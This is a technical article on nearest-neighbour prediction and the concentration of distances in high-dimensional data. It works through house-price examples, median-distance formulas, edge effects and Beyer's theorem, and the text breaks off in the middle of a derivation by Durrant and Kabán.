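# Nearest-neighbour distances in high dimension and the limits of learning from nearby examples

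## What does it mean to learn from nearby examples?

Nearest-neighbour methods predict the answer for a new case from the known cases that most resemble it. An estate agent who prices a house by looking up what similar houses sold for works this way, and so does a program that labels a photograph by finding the most similar photographs in a labelled collection. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges set out the basic procedure in 1951. It requires only examples with known answers and a way to measure how alike two cases are, so the estate agent does not need a theory of why houses cost what they do.

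Learning from nearby examples becomes harder when many numbers describe each case. With two or three numbers, a modest set of examples will usually include one close to any new case. With hundreds, the closest example tends to be far away and may be hardly closer than all the others. How much this matters in practice depends on the data. The same geometry is also relevant to generative models, programs that learn to produce new images or sounds by training on noisy copies of real ones.

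### Cases as points

Before a computer can compare two cases, someone has to write each one as a list of numbers. A list of $d$ numbers gives the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, just as two numbers give the location of a place on a map. The number $d$ is the dimension of the data.

A patient record might contain age, weight, blood pressure and forty laboratory values, with a yes-or-no entry such as smoking written as 1 or 0. One common way to describe a text is to count how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs, which gives tens of thousands of coordinates, most of them zero. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue intensity at each pixel, has 49,152 coordinates. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020), in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, describe a pedestrian detector trained on images of this size. To correct the detector's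 mistakes, they instead described each image by 4,096 numbers that the detector's neural network computed from it. So data for the same object can have different dimensions, depending on the description someone chooses.

Once every case is a point, a data set is a cloud of points. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, build their textbook around this picture, because tasks such as classification, prediction and the removal of noise then become questions about the cloud's geometry. The usual measure of likeness is Euclidean distance, which extends Pythagoras' theorem to $d$ coordinates:

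$$\|x-y\| = \sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + (x_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_d-y_d)^2}.$$

Each coordinate adds a term that is zero or positive, so an extra coordinate can increase the distance between two points but never reduce it. The training points are the examples with known answers. The query point is the new point whose answer someone wants, and its nearest neighbour is the training point closest to it.

### Pricing a house from its neighbours

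Suppose the query is a 30-year-old house of 100 square metres, and five houses have sold recently. The two coordinates are floor area in tens of square metres and age in decades, so the query is the point (10, 3).

| House | Area (10 m²) | Age (decades) | Price (thousand euros) | Distance from query | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 300 | 1 | 0.88 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 360 | 2 | 0.61 |
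| C | 10 | 6 | 270 | 3 | 0.32 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 210 | 5 | 0.04 |
| E | 16 | 11 | 520 | 10 | 0.000004 |

The method of $k$ nearest neighbours computes the distance from the query point to every training point, keeps the $k$ closest and averages their answers. With $k=1$ it copies the price of house A and predicts 300,000 euros. With $k=3$ it averages A, B and C and predicts 310,000. (When the answer is a category, such as "car" or "bicycle", the method predicts the most common category among the neighbours.) If $k$ is small, one odd sale can distort the prediction, but a large $k$ includes houses that have little in common with the query. At $k=5$ the prediction rises to 332,000, mostly because of house E.

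Kernel averaging avoids the sharp cut-off. A kernel is a function that turns a distance into a weight, large for near points and small for far ones. A common choice gives a training point at distance $r$ the weight

$$w = e^{-r^2/2h^2},$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly influence fades. The last column of the table uses $h=2$. The method multiplies each price by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights, which here comes to about 312,000 euros. House A carries nearly half of the total weight and house E practically none. As $h$ shrinks towards zero the prediction approaches the price of the nearest house, and as $h$ grows it approaches the plain average of all five.

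Both procedures are local methods, meaning that their predictions at a point depend mainly on the training points close to it. The predictions also depend on the choice of units. In the table, a difference of ten square metres counts as much as a difference of ten years. If we measured age in years instead of decades, house A would be at distance 10 and house B at distance 2, and the one-neighbour prediction would rise from 300,000 to 360,000 euros.

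### The premise and its two requirements

Local methods assume that points close together have similar answers. This assumption helps at a particular query point only if some training point is close to that point and meaningfully closer than the others.

How close a neighbour must be to be useful depends on how fast the answer changes with distance. Suppose that the price never changes by more than 40,000 euros per unit of distance, which holds for every pair of houses in the table. House A is at distance 1, so the query's price must be within 40,000 euros of 300,000. For a different query, a 190-year-old house of 300 square metres, the nearest neighbour is house E, at a distance of about 16.1. House E is clearly the nearest, since the next closest, house C, is almost 50% farther away. But by the same reasoning, the query's price is only known to be within 645,000 euros of 520,000, a range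 too wide to be of much use to the estate agent.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, given unlimited examples, the one-neighbour rule makes at most twice as many classification errors as the best possible rule. Their guarantee relies on the nearest neighbour converging on the query point as examples are added. It does not establish how many examples that takes, and the number depends heavily on the dimension.

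The nearest example can be close to the query point without having a clear margin over the others. Suppose the recent sales all lie on a small circle around the query point, at distance 1 give or take 0.01. A difference of 0.01 amounts to a tenth of a square metre of floor or five weeks of age, which is too small to trust in a survey, so which house counts as nearest is almost a matter of chance. If all the houses sold for about the same price, any of them would do. If their prices ranged from 260,000 to 340,000 euros, the nearest one is no better a guide than the rest, and it is sensible to average them. The problem is more serious when similar and dissimilar examples all lie at nearly the same large distance. Choosing the nearest may then be little better than choosing at random, unless the small differences in distance still reflect real similarity.

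Whether a margin matters also depends on the method. For two training points at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$, the kernel above gives weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = e^{(r_2^2-r_1^2)/2h^2}.$$

Suppose two training points lie at distances 10 and 10.4 from the query, a gap of 4 per cent. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10, the nearer point gets only 4 per cent more weight, but with a bandwidth of 2 it gets nearly three times as much. Such a small percentage gap can therefore decide a prediction, though a method that magnifies small gaps also magnifies errors in them.

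The two requirements are independent. Multiplying every training point's distance from the query point by ten moves the nearest neighbour farther away but leaves the ratios between those distances unchanged. Shrinking the circle of houses brings every neighbour closer without making any of them stand out.

Writers on high-dimensional data often draw a similar line between sparse data and nearly equal distances, but the division is too neat. Sparse data harm nearest-neighbour prediction directly, even where the distances differ plainly, as the 300-square-metre house shows. *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples* (2021) shows twenty random points looking progressively sparser in one, two and three dimensions, and treats the shrinking variation in distance as a separate issue. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) also separates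 the two challenges. It links sparse data to overfitting (good performance on the training examples and poor performance on new ones) and nearly equal distances to the failure of $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Bellman's "curse of dimensionality"

Both difficulties are called the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase that Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who founded dynamic programming, coined for a different problem. He was studying decisions made in stages. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the classical approach treated a process with $N$ stages as a single optimisation over $N$ variables, and the work grew exponentially with $N$. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, finds the phrase in the preface to a 1956 technical report. There Bellman described the difficulty of problems with many variables, then wrote, "All this may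 be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'."

Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, considered storing a function in a computer as a table of its values at the points of a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the table needs 100 entries for one variable, a million for three and ten billion for five. A million was already too many for the machines of the time. Bellman and Dreyfus instead approximated the function by a polynomial and stored its coefficients, which took 3,003 numbers for five variables at the finer of their two settings. The saving depended on the assumption that a polynomial of moderate degree would fit the whole function well.

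Bandeira and colleagues note that 100 points cover a line of length one at a spacing of 0.01, while a five-dimensional unit cube needs ten billion points for the same spacing. If the number of examples stays fixed while the number of coordinates rises, the density of the data falls exponentially.

Other uses of the phrase have less to do with this. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, it means that the cost of even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with dimension. Mathematicians have proved this for some problems, such as numerical integration of certain classes of functions, but it is not true of convex optimisation. Ellis uses the phrase for three further facts, one about counting the possible settings of yes-or-no variables and two about where random points tend to lie. IEEE's *High dimensional data* treats it as the name of a family of related effects.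 A claim that a method "suffers from the curse" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the effect, since a method can avoid one and still be subject to another.

### The normal distribution with independent coordinates

To calculate how far apart data points typically lie, one needs a model of where they come from. The standard choice is the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A single coordinate $x_1$ with mean 0 and variance 1 (the variance is the average squared deviation from the mean) has the density

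$$p(x_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x_1^2/2}.$$

Now draw $d$ coordinates independently, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. Their densities multiply, the exponents add, and the density of the whole point is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\|x\|^2/2}.$$

This formula depends on $x$ only through $\|x\|$, its distance from the origin, so the distribution stays the same under any rotation about the origin. Because the coordinates are independent, the squared distance between two independently drawn points is a sum of $d$ independent terms, one for each coordinate, and many results in probability theory apply to such sums.

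The normal distribution is also the usual model of noise. To make a noisy copy of a point, we add an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the square root of the variance) to each coordinate. A larger $\sigma$ means stronger noise. If the original coordinate was normal with variance 1, the noisy one is normal with variance $1+\sigma^2$.

In high dimension, unlike in one dimension, few points drawn from a bell curve land near the origin. The density is still highest there, but the region near the origin holds too small a share of the volume to contain many points. Ellis calculates how much of the probability falls where the density is at least half its peak value. The share is about 76 per cent in one dimension, 50 per cent in two, about 7 per cent in five and 0.2 per cent in nine.

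Real data rarely follow this model of independent normal coordinates. Large houses tend to have more rooms, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Gorban and colleagues relay an objection by V. Kůrková that many attractive theorems about high dimension assume independent samples from very simple distributions, which large real data sets do not resemble. The objection is fair, and it limits what calculations with independent normal coordinates can tell us about photographs or patient records. Those calculations are still the natural place to begin, because they give exact answers and isolate the effect of dimension.

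## How far away is the nearest neighbour?

Take a query point and $n$ data points drawn independently from one distribution. Write $F(r)$ for the probability that a single data point falls within distance $r$ of the query. The nearest neighbour is farther away than $r$ exactly when all $n$ points miss the ball of that radius around the query. Each point misses it with probability $1-F(r)$, and the draws are independent, so the distance $D$ to the nearest neighbour satisfies

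$$P(D > r) = \bigl(1-F(r)\bigr)^n.$$

This holds for any distribution in any dimension. In *Curse of Dimensionality*, Koski works it out for points spread evenly over a unit cube, where $F(r)$ is the volume of the part of the ball inside the cube.

The median distance $m$, which the nearest neighbour exceeds in half of all samples, comes from setting the right-hand side to one half:

$$F(m) = 1 - 2^{-1/n} \approx \frac{0.693}{n}.$$

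With 1,000 data points, the distance to the nearest neighbour is typically the radius of a ball that holds 0.07 per cent of the distribution. That radius depends on the dimension.

### The small-ball formula

A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $V_d r^d$, where

$$V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This gives the familiar $\pi r^2$ for $d=2$ and $\tfrac43\pi r^3$ for $d=3$. If the ball is so small that the density $p$ of the data hardly changes across it, the probability of landing inside is about the density at the query $x$ times the volume:

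$$F(r) \approx p(x)\,V_d\,r^d.$$

For normal data in a fixed dimension, *A Normality Test for High-dimensional Data based on a Nearest Neighbor Approach* (2019) confirms that the probability is of order $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks. Putting this into the equation for the median gives

$$m \approx \left(\frac{0.693}{n\,p(x)\,V_d}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The number of points enters only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as much data. That is four times as much in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about $10^{15}$ times in fifty. Conversely, doubling the data brings the nearest neighbour 29 per cent closer in two dimensions, 7 per cent closer in ten and 1.4 per cent closer in fifty. (If the data really vary along fewer than $d$ coordinates, the smaller number takes the place of $d$.)

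There is a quick way to see where the power comes from. Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti (2003), in *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution*, divide a unit volume containing $N$ random points into $N$ equal cells. Each cell holds one point on average and has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$, so neighbours should be about that far apart. They then derive the exact mean, which for large $N$ is close to

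$$R_d\;\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac1d\right) N^{-1/d},$$

where $R_d$ is the radius of a ball of volume one. The gamma factor always lies between 0.88 and 1, so the constant that matters is $R_d$. It is 0.56 in two dimensions, 0.91 in ten, 1.80 in fifty and 7.7 in a thousand, and for large $d$ it grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/2\pi e}$, as Bandeira and colleagues show. The quick argument misses this growth. In high dimension the factor $N^{-1/d}$ stays close to one for any realistic $N$, and the constant in front of it keeps rising.

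Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti's result also covers more distant neighbours. In two dimensions, the tenth-nearest neighbour is on average 3.5 times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions it is 32 per cent farther away, and in fifty only 6 per cent. In high dimension, a method that averages ten neighbours instead of copying the nearest therefore uses examples that are only slightly farther away, mainly because the nearest neighbour is not close either.

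### Uniform points in a ball and in a cube

One case needs no approximation at all. Spread $n$ points evenly over a ball of radius 1 and put the query at its centre. The share of the ball's volume within distance $r$ of the centre is exactly $r^d$, so the median distance to the nearest point is

$$m = \left(1-2^{-1/n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

For $n=500$ the bracket equals 0.001385, and its tenth root is 0.52. So with 500 points in ten dimensions, the inner half of the radius typically contains no points.

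| Dimension | Median nearest distance with 500 points | Points needed for a median of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 693 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 7 billion |
| 20 | 0.72 | $7\times10^{19}$ |
| 100 | 0.94 | $7\times10^{99}$ |

Nearly all the points in the ten-dimensional ball are close to its surface. Half of them lie more than 0.93 from the centre, and so within 0.07 of the surface, but the median distance from any query in the ball to its nearest data point is at least 0.52. Most of the points are therefore much closer to the edge of the data than to one another. A prediction near the edge has to extrapolate from neighbours on one side, which is usually harder than interpolating between neighbours all around.

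A similar calculation applies to a method that takes a fixed share of the data as its neighbourhood. In a $d$-dimensional unit cube filled evenly with points, a smaller cube that holds a share $f$ of them has edges of length $f^{1/d}$. In ten dimensions, a cube holding 1 per cent of the points has edges of length $0.01^{1/10} = 0.63$, or 63 per cent of every coordinate's range, and one holding 10 per cent spans 79 per cent. Koski gives a more extreme case in a hundred dimensions, where a subcube spanning 95 per cent of every coordinate's range holds only 0.6 per cent of the points. Averaging over such a neighbourhood is hardly local, and shrinking the neighbourhood leaves fewer points to average.

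### Edge effects in a bounded cube

For a query in a cube, the small-ball formula is exact only while the ball fits inside the cube. The largest ball that fits has radius ½ and sits at the centre. Koski calculates that this ball can be expected to contain one random point when there are about 401 points in ten dimensions, or about 40.6 million in twenty. With fewer points, the ball that reaches the nearest neighbour usually extends outside the cube, where there is no data.

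The centre is also the most favourable place for a query. In ten dimensions, half of random query points lie within 0.034 of a face, and in fifty dimensions within 0.007. When a query lies on a face, half of any small ball around it falls outside the cube. When it lies in a corner, only $2^{-d}$ of the ball is inside. Since the probability that a data point falls in the ball grows as $r^d$, the nearest neighbour of a corner query is about twice as far away as that of an interior query.

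In a simulation reported in *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes*, Pestov (2008) drew 10,000 random points from the 50-dimensional unit cube and measured the distance from each of 2,000 random queries to the nearest of those points. The median of these distances was 1.97, and the mean distance between two points was 2.87, so the nearest point was typically more than two-thirds as far away as an average one.

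For this case the small-ball formula, with density 1, gives

$$m \approx R_{50}\left(\frac{0.693}{10{,}000}\right)^{1/50} = 1.80 \times 0.826 = 1.49,$$

well short of the measured 1.97. Neglected edges account for the difference. A ball of radius 1.97 in fifty dimensions has about 90 times the volume of the whole cube, yet around a typical query it contains only about 0.007 per cent of the cube. Less than a millionth of the ball lies where there are any data.

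Arya, Mount and Narayan (1996) write in *Accounting for boundary effects in nearest-neighbor searching* that most average-case analyses of search algorithms assumed that $n$ is so large relative to $d$ that edges do not matter. They point out that many applications, such as data compression, do not meet this assumption.

Edges also distort other quantities that statisticians compute from neighbours. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that a point near a boundary is in effect missing many of its neighbours, so even the best methods for estimating the dimension of a data set tend to underestimate it for balls and cubes. *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (2025) examines how edges affect bias. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour is of order $(k/n)^{1/d}$ both near the boundary and away from it. When the ball around the query fits inside the region that holds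 the data, the offsets of neighbours on opposite sides partly cancel, so their average offset from the query is of a smaller order than the distance, but this cancellation fails near the boundary.

### Normal data with too few points for a small ball

Normal data have no edges, but the small-ball formula fails for them too unless $n$ is exponentially large in $d$. A much better approximation starts by writing the squared distance as a sum over coordinates.

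Let the data points be standard normal, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and fix a query $x$. In coordinate $j$, the squared difference $(y_j-x_j)^2$ between a data point $y$ and the query has mean $1+x_j^2$ and variance $2+4x_j^2$. Adding up the coordinates, the squared distance $S$ has

$$\text{mean } d+\|x\|^2, \qquad \text{variance } 2d+4\|x\|^2.$$

A query drawn from the same distribution has a squared length of about $d$, because each squared coordinate averages 1. For a query of that typical length, the mean is $2d$ and the variance $6d$. (Two random normal points, whose distances Thirey and Hickman (2015), in *Distribution of Euclidean Distances Between Randomly Distributed Gaussian Points in n-Space*, study, have a squared distance of variance $8d$. The additional $2d$ reflects variation in the query's own length, which shifts all its distances together and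 so brings no single neighbour closer than the rest.)

Take $d = 1{,}000$. The squared distances then average 2,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6{,}000} \approx 77.5$, and a typical distance is $\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 44.7$. Because $S$ is a sum of many independent terms, its distribution is close to normal, and the question becomes how far the smallest of $n$ normal numbers falls below their mean. Biau and Mason (2013), in *High-Dimensional p-Norms*, use the standard answer, which is about $b_n$ standard deviations, with

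$$b_n = \sqrt{2\ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}.$$

For a million points, $b_n$ is 4.77, and the median of the smallest value is slightly further from the mean, at 4.83 standard deviations below it. The smallest squared distance is therefore about $2{,}000 - 4.83\times77.5 = 1{,}626$, so the nearest neighbour is about 40.3 away.

This figure needs a small correction because a normal approximation is least reliable far out in the tail. Biau and Mason's theorem for a growing number of points covers only sample sizes that grow more slowly than $d^{1/5}$, and a million points in a thousand dimensions is far outside that range. However, $S$ exactly follows a non-central chi-square distribution, which is slightly skewed, with a shorter lower tail than the normal curve. Using this distribution raises the estimate of the smallest squared distance to about 1,646 and of the nearest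 distance to 40.6, so the nearest of a million points is only 9 per cent closer than a typical one.

| Number of points ($d=1{,}000$) | Median nearest distance | As a share of the typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 42.0 | 94% |
| One million | 40.6 | 91% |
| One billion | 39.5 | 88% |
| One trillion | 38.7 | 86% |

Each thousandfold increase in the data brings the nearest neighbour closer by about one unit, and by less each time, because $b_n$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

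The size of the gap barely depends on the dimension. Near its mean, a squared distance with standard deviation $\sqrt{6d}$ corresponds to a distance with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sqrt{6d}}{2\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{\sqrt3}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

With a million points, the nearest neighbour is therefore about 4.2 units closer than a typical point whether $d$ is 1,000 or 100,000. At $d=100{,}000$, though, the typical distance is 447 and the nearest neighbour is at about 443, which is less than 1 per cent closer.

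In a thousand dimensions, a typical query is closer to the average of a million data points than to any of the points themselves. The average nearly coincides with the origin, which is $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 31.6$ from the query, while the nearest point is 40.6 away.

How badly does the small-ball formula do here? The density at a typical query is $(2\pi)^{-d/2}e^{-d/2}$. Multiplying by the volume of the ball and simplifying the gamma function for large $d$ gives

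$$F(r) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi d}}\left(\frac{r^2}{d}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a million points in a thousand dimensions, this formula puts the nearest neighbour at 31.3 instead of 40.6. At $r=32$ it already gives a probability of about 2,500, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The formula treats the density as constant across the ball, but a ball of radius 40 around this query includes both the densest part of the distribution and regions with practically no data. Compared with the exact probability, the formula is accurate only for radii well below $(4d)^{1/4}$, or about 8 in this case. Bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of 8 would take about $10^{599}$ points.

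Treating the squared distance as a sum also works for Pestov's cube. From a typical query in fifty dimensions, the squared distances to the data have mean $50/6 = 8.33$ and variance $50/30 = 1.67$. The smallest of 10,000 normal numbers lies about 3.81 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a nearest distance of 1.85. Allowing for the skew raises this to about 1.95, which is much closer to the 1.97 that Pestov measured than the small-ball formula's 1.49.

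### Reaching half the typical distance

Suppose someone wants a neighbour that is clearly closer than the rest, say at half the typical distance. For the normal example with $d=1{,}000$ this means a distance of 22.4, or a squared distance of 500 where the average is 2,000. That is more than 19 standard deviations below the mean, too far out for the normal approximation to be any use. A standard tool for such rare events is the Chernoff bound, which holds for every $\theta>0$:

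$$P(S \le s) \;\le\; e^{\theta s}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\theta S}\right].$$

For a query of typical length, the expectation on the right works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\theta S}\right] = (1+2\theta)^{-d/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta d}{1+2\theta}\right).$$

Half the typical distance corresponds to $s = d/2$. With this value the bound becomes $e^{-d\,g(\theta)}$, where

$$g(\theta) = \tfrac12\ln(1+2\theta) + \frac{\theta}{1+2\theta} - \frac{\theta}{2}.$$

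The bound is tightest at $\theta = \sqrt3/2$, where $g$ reaches its maximum of $0.3865$. For $d=1{,}000$, the probability that a given data point lies within half the typical distance is therefore at most $e^{-386.5}$, or about $10^{-168}$. Replacing the inequality with a close approximation lowers this to $3\times10^{-170}$. A data set would need about $2\times10^{169}$ points to have an even chance of containing such a neighbour, whereas the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around $10^{80}$ atoms.

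The number of points needed grows roughly as $1.47^d$, so every six extra coordinates multiply it by about ten. This growth is exponential, but slower than the factor of $2^d$ in the small-ball formula, because that factor applies only to balls that are already small. An ordinary data set can have enough points in ten or twenty dimensions, but no data set can in a few hundred, as long as the coordinates really are independent.

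For data in the unit cube, *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* (Giannella, 2009) also finds that the dividing line is exponential in the dimension $d$. If the number of points $n$ grows more slowly than any exponential in $d$, the distances from any query become nearly equal. With more than $[4(1+\epsilon)]^d$ points, there is a large set of queries for which the farthest point still has a real chance of being more than $1+\epsilon$ times as far away as the nearest. In fifty dimensions, that threshold is more than $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$ points, while Pestov's simulation used 10,000.

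## Why do distances become nearly equal in high dimension?

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Suppose the coordinates are independent and alike, and each term has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The means add up, and so do the variances, so over $d$ coordinates the squared distance has mean $\mu d$ and standard deviation $\tau\sqrt d$. An unusually large difference in one coordinate tends to meet an unusually small one in another, so the total varies much less than it would if all the terms rose and fell together. As a share of the mean, the spread is

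$$\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{\mu d} = \frac{\tau}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

For two random points in a unit cube, $\mu = 1/6$ and $\tau^2 = 7/180$, so the standard deviation of the squared distance is $1.18/\sqrt d$ of its mean. Taking the square root halves a small relative spread, so the standard deviation of the distance itself is about $0.59/\sqrt d$ of its mean. That is 19 per cent in ten dimensions, 6 per cent in a hundred and 0.6 per cent in ten thousand.

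In this effect, called distance concentration, the ratios between distances approach 1, but their absolute spread does not shrink. The typical distance in the cube grows as $\sqrt d$, while its standard deviation stays near 0.24. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives the matching result for the extremes, that the gap between the farthest and the nearest neighbour tends to a constant that depends on the number of points and not on the dimension. For a million normally distributed points and a typical query, the farthest point is therefore 20 per cent farther away than the nearest in 1,000 dimensions, and only 2 per cent farther in 100,000.

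### Beyer's theorem

Independent coordinates are the simplest cause of concentration, but a much weaker condition is enough. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, consider a sequence of data distributions and query distributions, one pair for each dimension. For every $d$ they draw $n$ data points independently, and a query independently of them, with $n$ the same throughout. Write $D$ for the distance from the query to a random data point, and $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ for the distances to the nearest and farthest of the $n$ points. For a fixed exponent $p>0$, the relative variance is

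$$RV_d = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[D^p]\right)^2}.$$

**Theorem.** If $RV_d \to 0$ as $d\to\infty$, then for every $\epsilon>0$

$$P\bigl(D_{\max} \le (1+\epsilon)\,D_{\min}\bigr) \to 1.$$

The proof needs only Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Divide the $p$-th power of each distance by its mean, and call the results $V_1,\dots,V_n$. Each has mean 1 and variance $RV_d$, so the chance that a given $V_i$ differs from 1 by more than $\delta$ is at most $RV_d/\delta^2$. The chance that at least one of the $n$ does so is at most $n$ times as large. If none does, every $V_i$ lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, and

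$$\left(\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}}\right)^p \le \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Now choose

$$\delta = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^p-1}{(1+\epsilon)^p+1}.$$

The right-hand side then equals $(1+\epsilon)^p$, and taking the $p$-th root gives $D_{\max}\le(1+\epsilon)D_{\min}$. Altogether,

$$P\bigl(D_{\max} > (1+\epsilon)\,D_{\min}\bigr) \le \frac{n\,RV_d}{\delta^2},$$

which goes to zero because $n$ and $\delta$ are fixed. (Beyer and colleagues argue through general limit theorems instead. Their printed proof loses the exponent $p$ at one step, but the slip does no harm, since the ratio of the $p$-th powers tends to 1 exactly when the ratio of the distances does.)

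The theorem does not give the rate at which distances become nearly equal as the dimension grows, and the bound in its proof is a poor estimate of that rate. For 1,000 uniform points in a cube, we might want a 99 per cent chance that the farthest is at most 10 per cent farther away than the nearest. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees this only above 15 million dimensions, but a normal approximation suggests that about 3,000 are enough.

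### Which data satisfy the condition?

The relative variance of the distances tends to zero as the dimension $d$ grows if the coordinates are independent and identically distributed with finite moments. If instead all the coordinates of a point are copies of a single number, the data lie on a diagonal line and every distance is $\sqrt d$ times a one-dimensional distance. The relative variance is then the same in every dimension.

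Distances can concentrate even when the coordinates are correlated. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, each coordinate is a new independent random number plus half of the previous coordinate, and the range of the new numbers grows as the square root of their position. Every pair of coordinates is correlated, and later coordinates vary more than earlier ones, but the relative variance still goes to zero. The influence of each new number halves at every step, so coordinates that are far apart are almost independent.

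Another example uses independent normal coordinates, the $i$-th with variance $1/i$. Although the first few coordinates vary the most, the relative variance of the squared distance goes to zero here too, but extremely slowly, as roughly $3.3/(\ln d)^2$. With a thousand such coordinates, distances concentrate only as much as they would with 34 coordinates of equal variance, and with a million, only as much as with 126. If the variances shrink faster, as $1/i^2$, the relative variance levels off at 0.8 and the distances never concentrate. Concentration therefore depends less on the number of coordinates than on how evenly the variance is spread among them.

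Beyer and colleagues also consider points spread over the surface of a cube. Each point has one coordinate equal to 0 or 1, which makes its coordinates dependent, but this affects only one or two of the $d$ terms summed to get a distance, so the distances still concentrate. The relative variance of the squared distance is $1/d$ for points at the corners of the cube and $1.4/d$ for points spread through its interior, so the corners give less contrast. But the corners are a finite set, so their fractal dimension (a measure of how fast the number of grid cells a set occupies grows as the cells shrink) is zero. A low fractal dimension therefore does not guarantee contrast.

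In clustered data, near and far points can remain clearly separated in any dimension if the query falls inside a cluster, because the members of that cluster are much closer to the query than all other points are. Their own distances to the query are still nearly equal, so Beyer and colleagues recommend returning the whole cluster rather than only the nearest member. If the query falls outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem, since the distances to the clusters are also nearly equal.

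### A million points and 13,500 images

Beyer and colleagues measured how quickly the contrast disappears by generating a million points in up to 100 dimensions and averaging $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ over 1,000 queries. For uniform data, the average was about $10^7$ in one dimension and six orders of magnitude lower in ten. In twenty dimensions, the farthest point was only four times as far as the nearest. The correlated sequence with the halving influence behaved almost exactly like the uniform data.

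The average for one dimension is a somewhat high starting point, because a few queries that land almost on top of a data point pull it up. With a million points on a line, a typical query has a ratio of about two million. Even from that value, the ratio collapses by ten dimensions.

A third data set had 100 coordinates but only two degrees of freedom. Beyer and colleagues drew two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ for each point and set every coordinate to $a_iU_1+b_iU_2$ with fixed constants, which places all the points on a plane. The ratio stayed about as high as for one- or two-dimensional uniform data, however many coordinates they added. This counts against the stronger claim in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) that concentration is intrinsic to high-dimensional geometry and does not depend on statistical assumptions. The paper bases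 that claim on finding that the contrast decays in the same way for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardisation. Dependence between coordinates can greatly affect the contrast, even if the shape of each coordinate's distribution matters little.

For real data, Beyer and colleagues used colour histograms of about 13,500 images. They reduced each histogram from 256 coordinates to 64 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. For 15 per cent of the queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. For half of the queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the tenth-nearest one.

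Beyer and colleagues were cautious about these results, because the contrast is far lower than in two or three dimensions and a colour histogram only roughly represents what an image shows. But the images kept much more contrast than their number of coordinates would suggest. With 64 independent uniform coordinates and the same number of points, the median point would be only about 1.4 times as far away as the nearest.

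### The converse, and data with shared hidden factors

Beyer's theorem shows that distances concentrate if their relative variance tends to 0, but not whether this condition is necessary. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove a converse, that the relative variance tends to 0 if $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$ tends to 1. They assume the sample is large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. If the ratio of those two values tends to 1, so does the ratio of every observed $D^p$ to the mean.

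The last step, from there to a vanishing variance, also needs a condition that rules out rare extreme distances. For example, a distance might equal $d$ with probability $1/d^2$ and otherwise be close to 1. Its variance stays near 1, but when $d$ is large, a sample of fixed size almost never includes the extreme value. Under that condition, distances keep their contrast if their relative variance stays away from zero.

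To see which data have this property, Durrant and Kabán write out the relative variance for a vector $x$, which can stand for the difference between a data point and a query:

$$RV_d = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(|x_i|^p,|x_j|^p\bigr)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}|x_i|^p\;\mathbb{E}|x_j|^p}.$$

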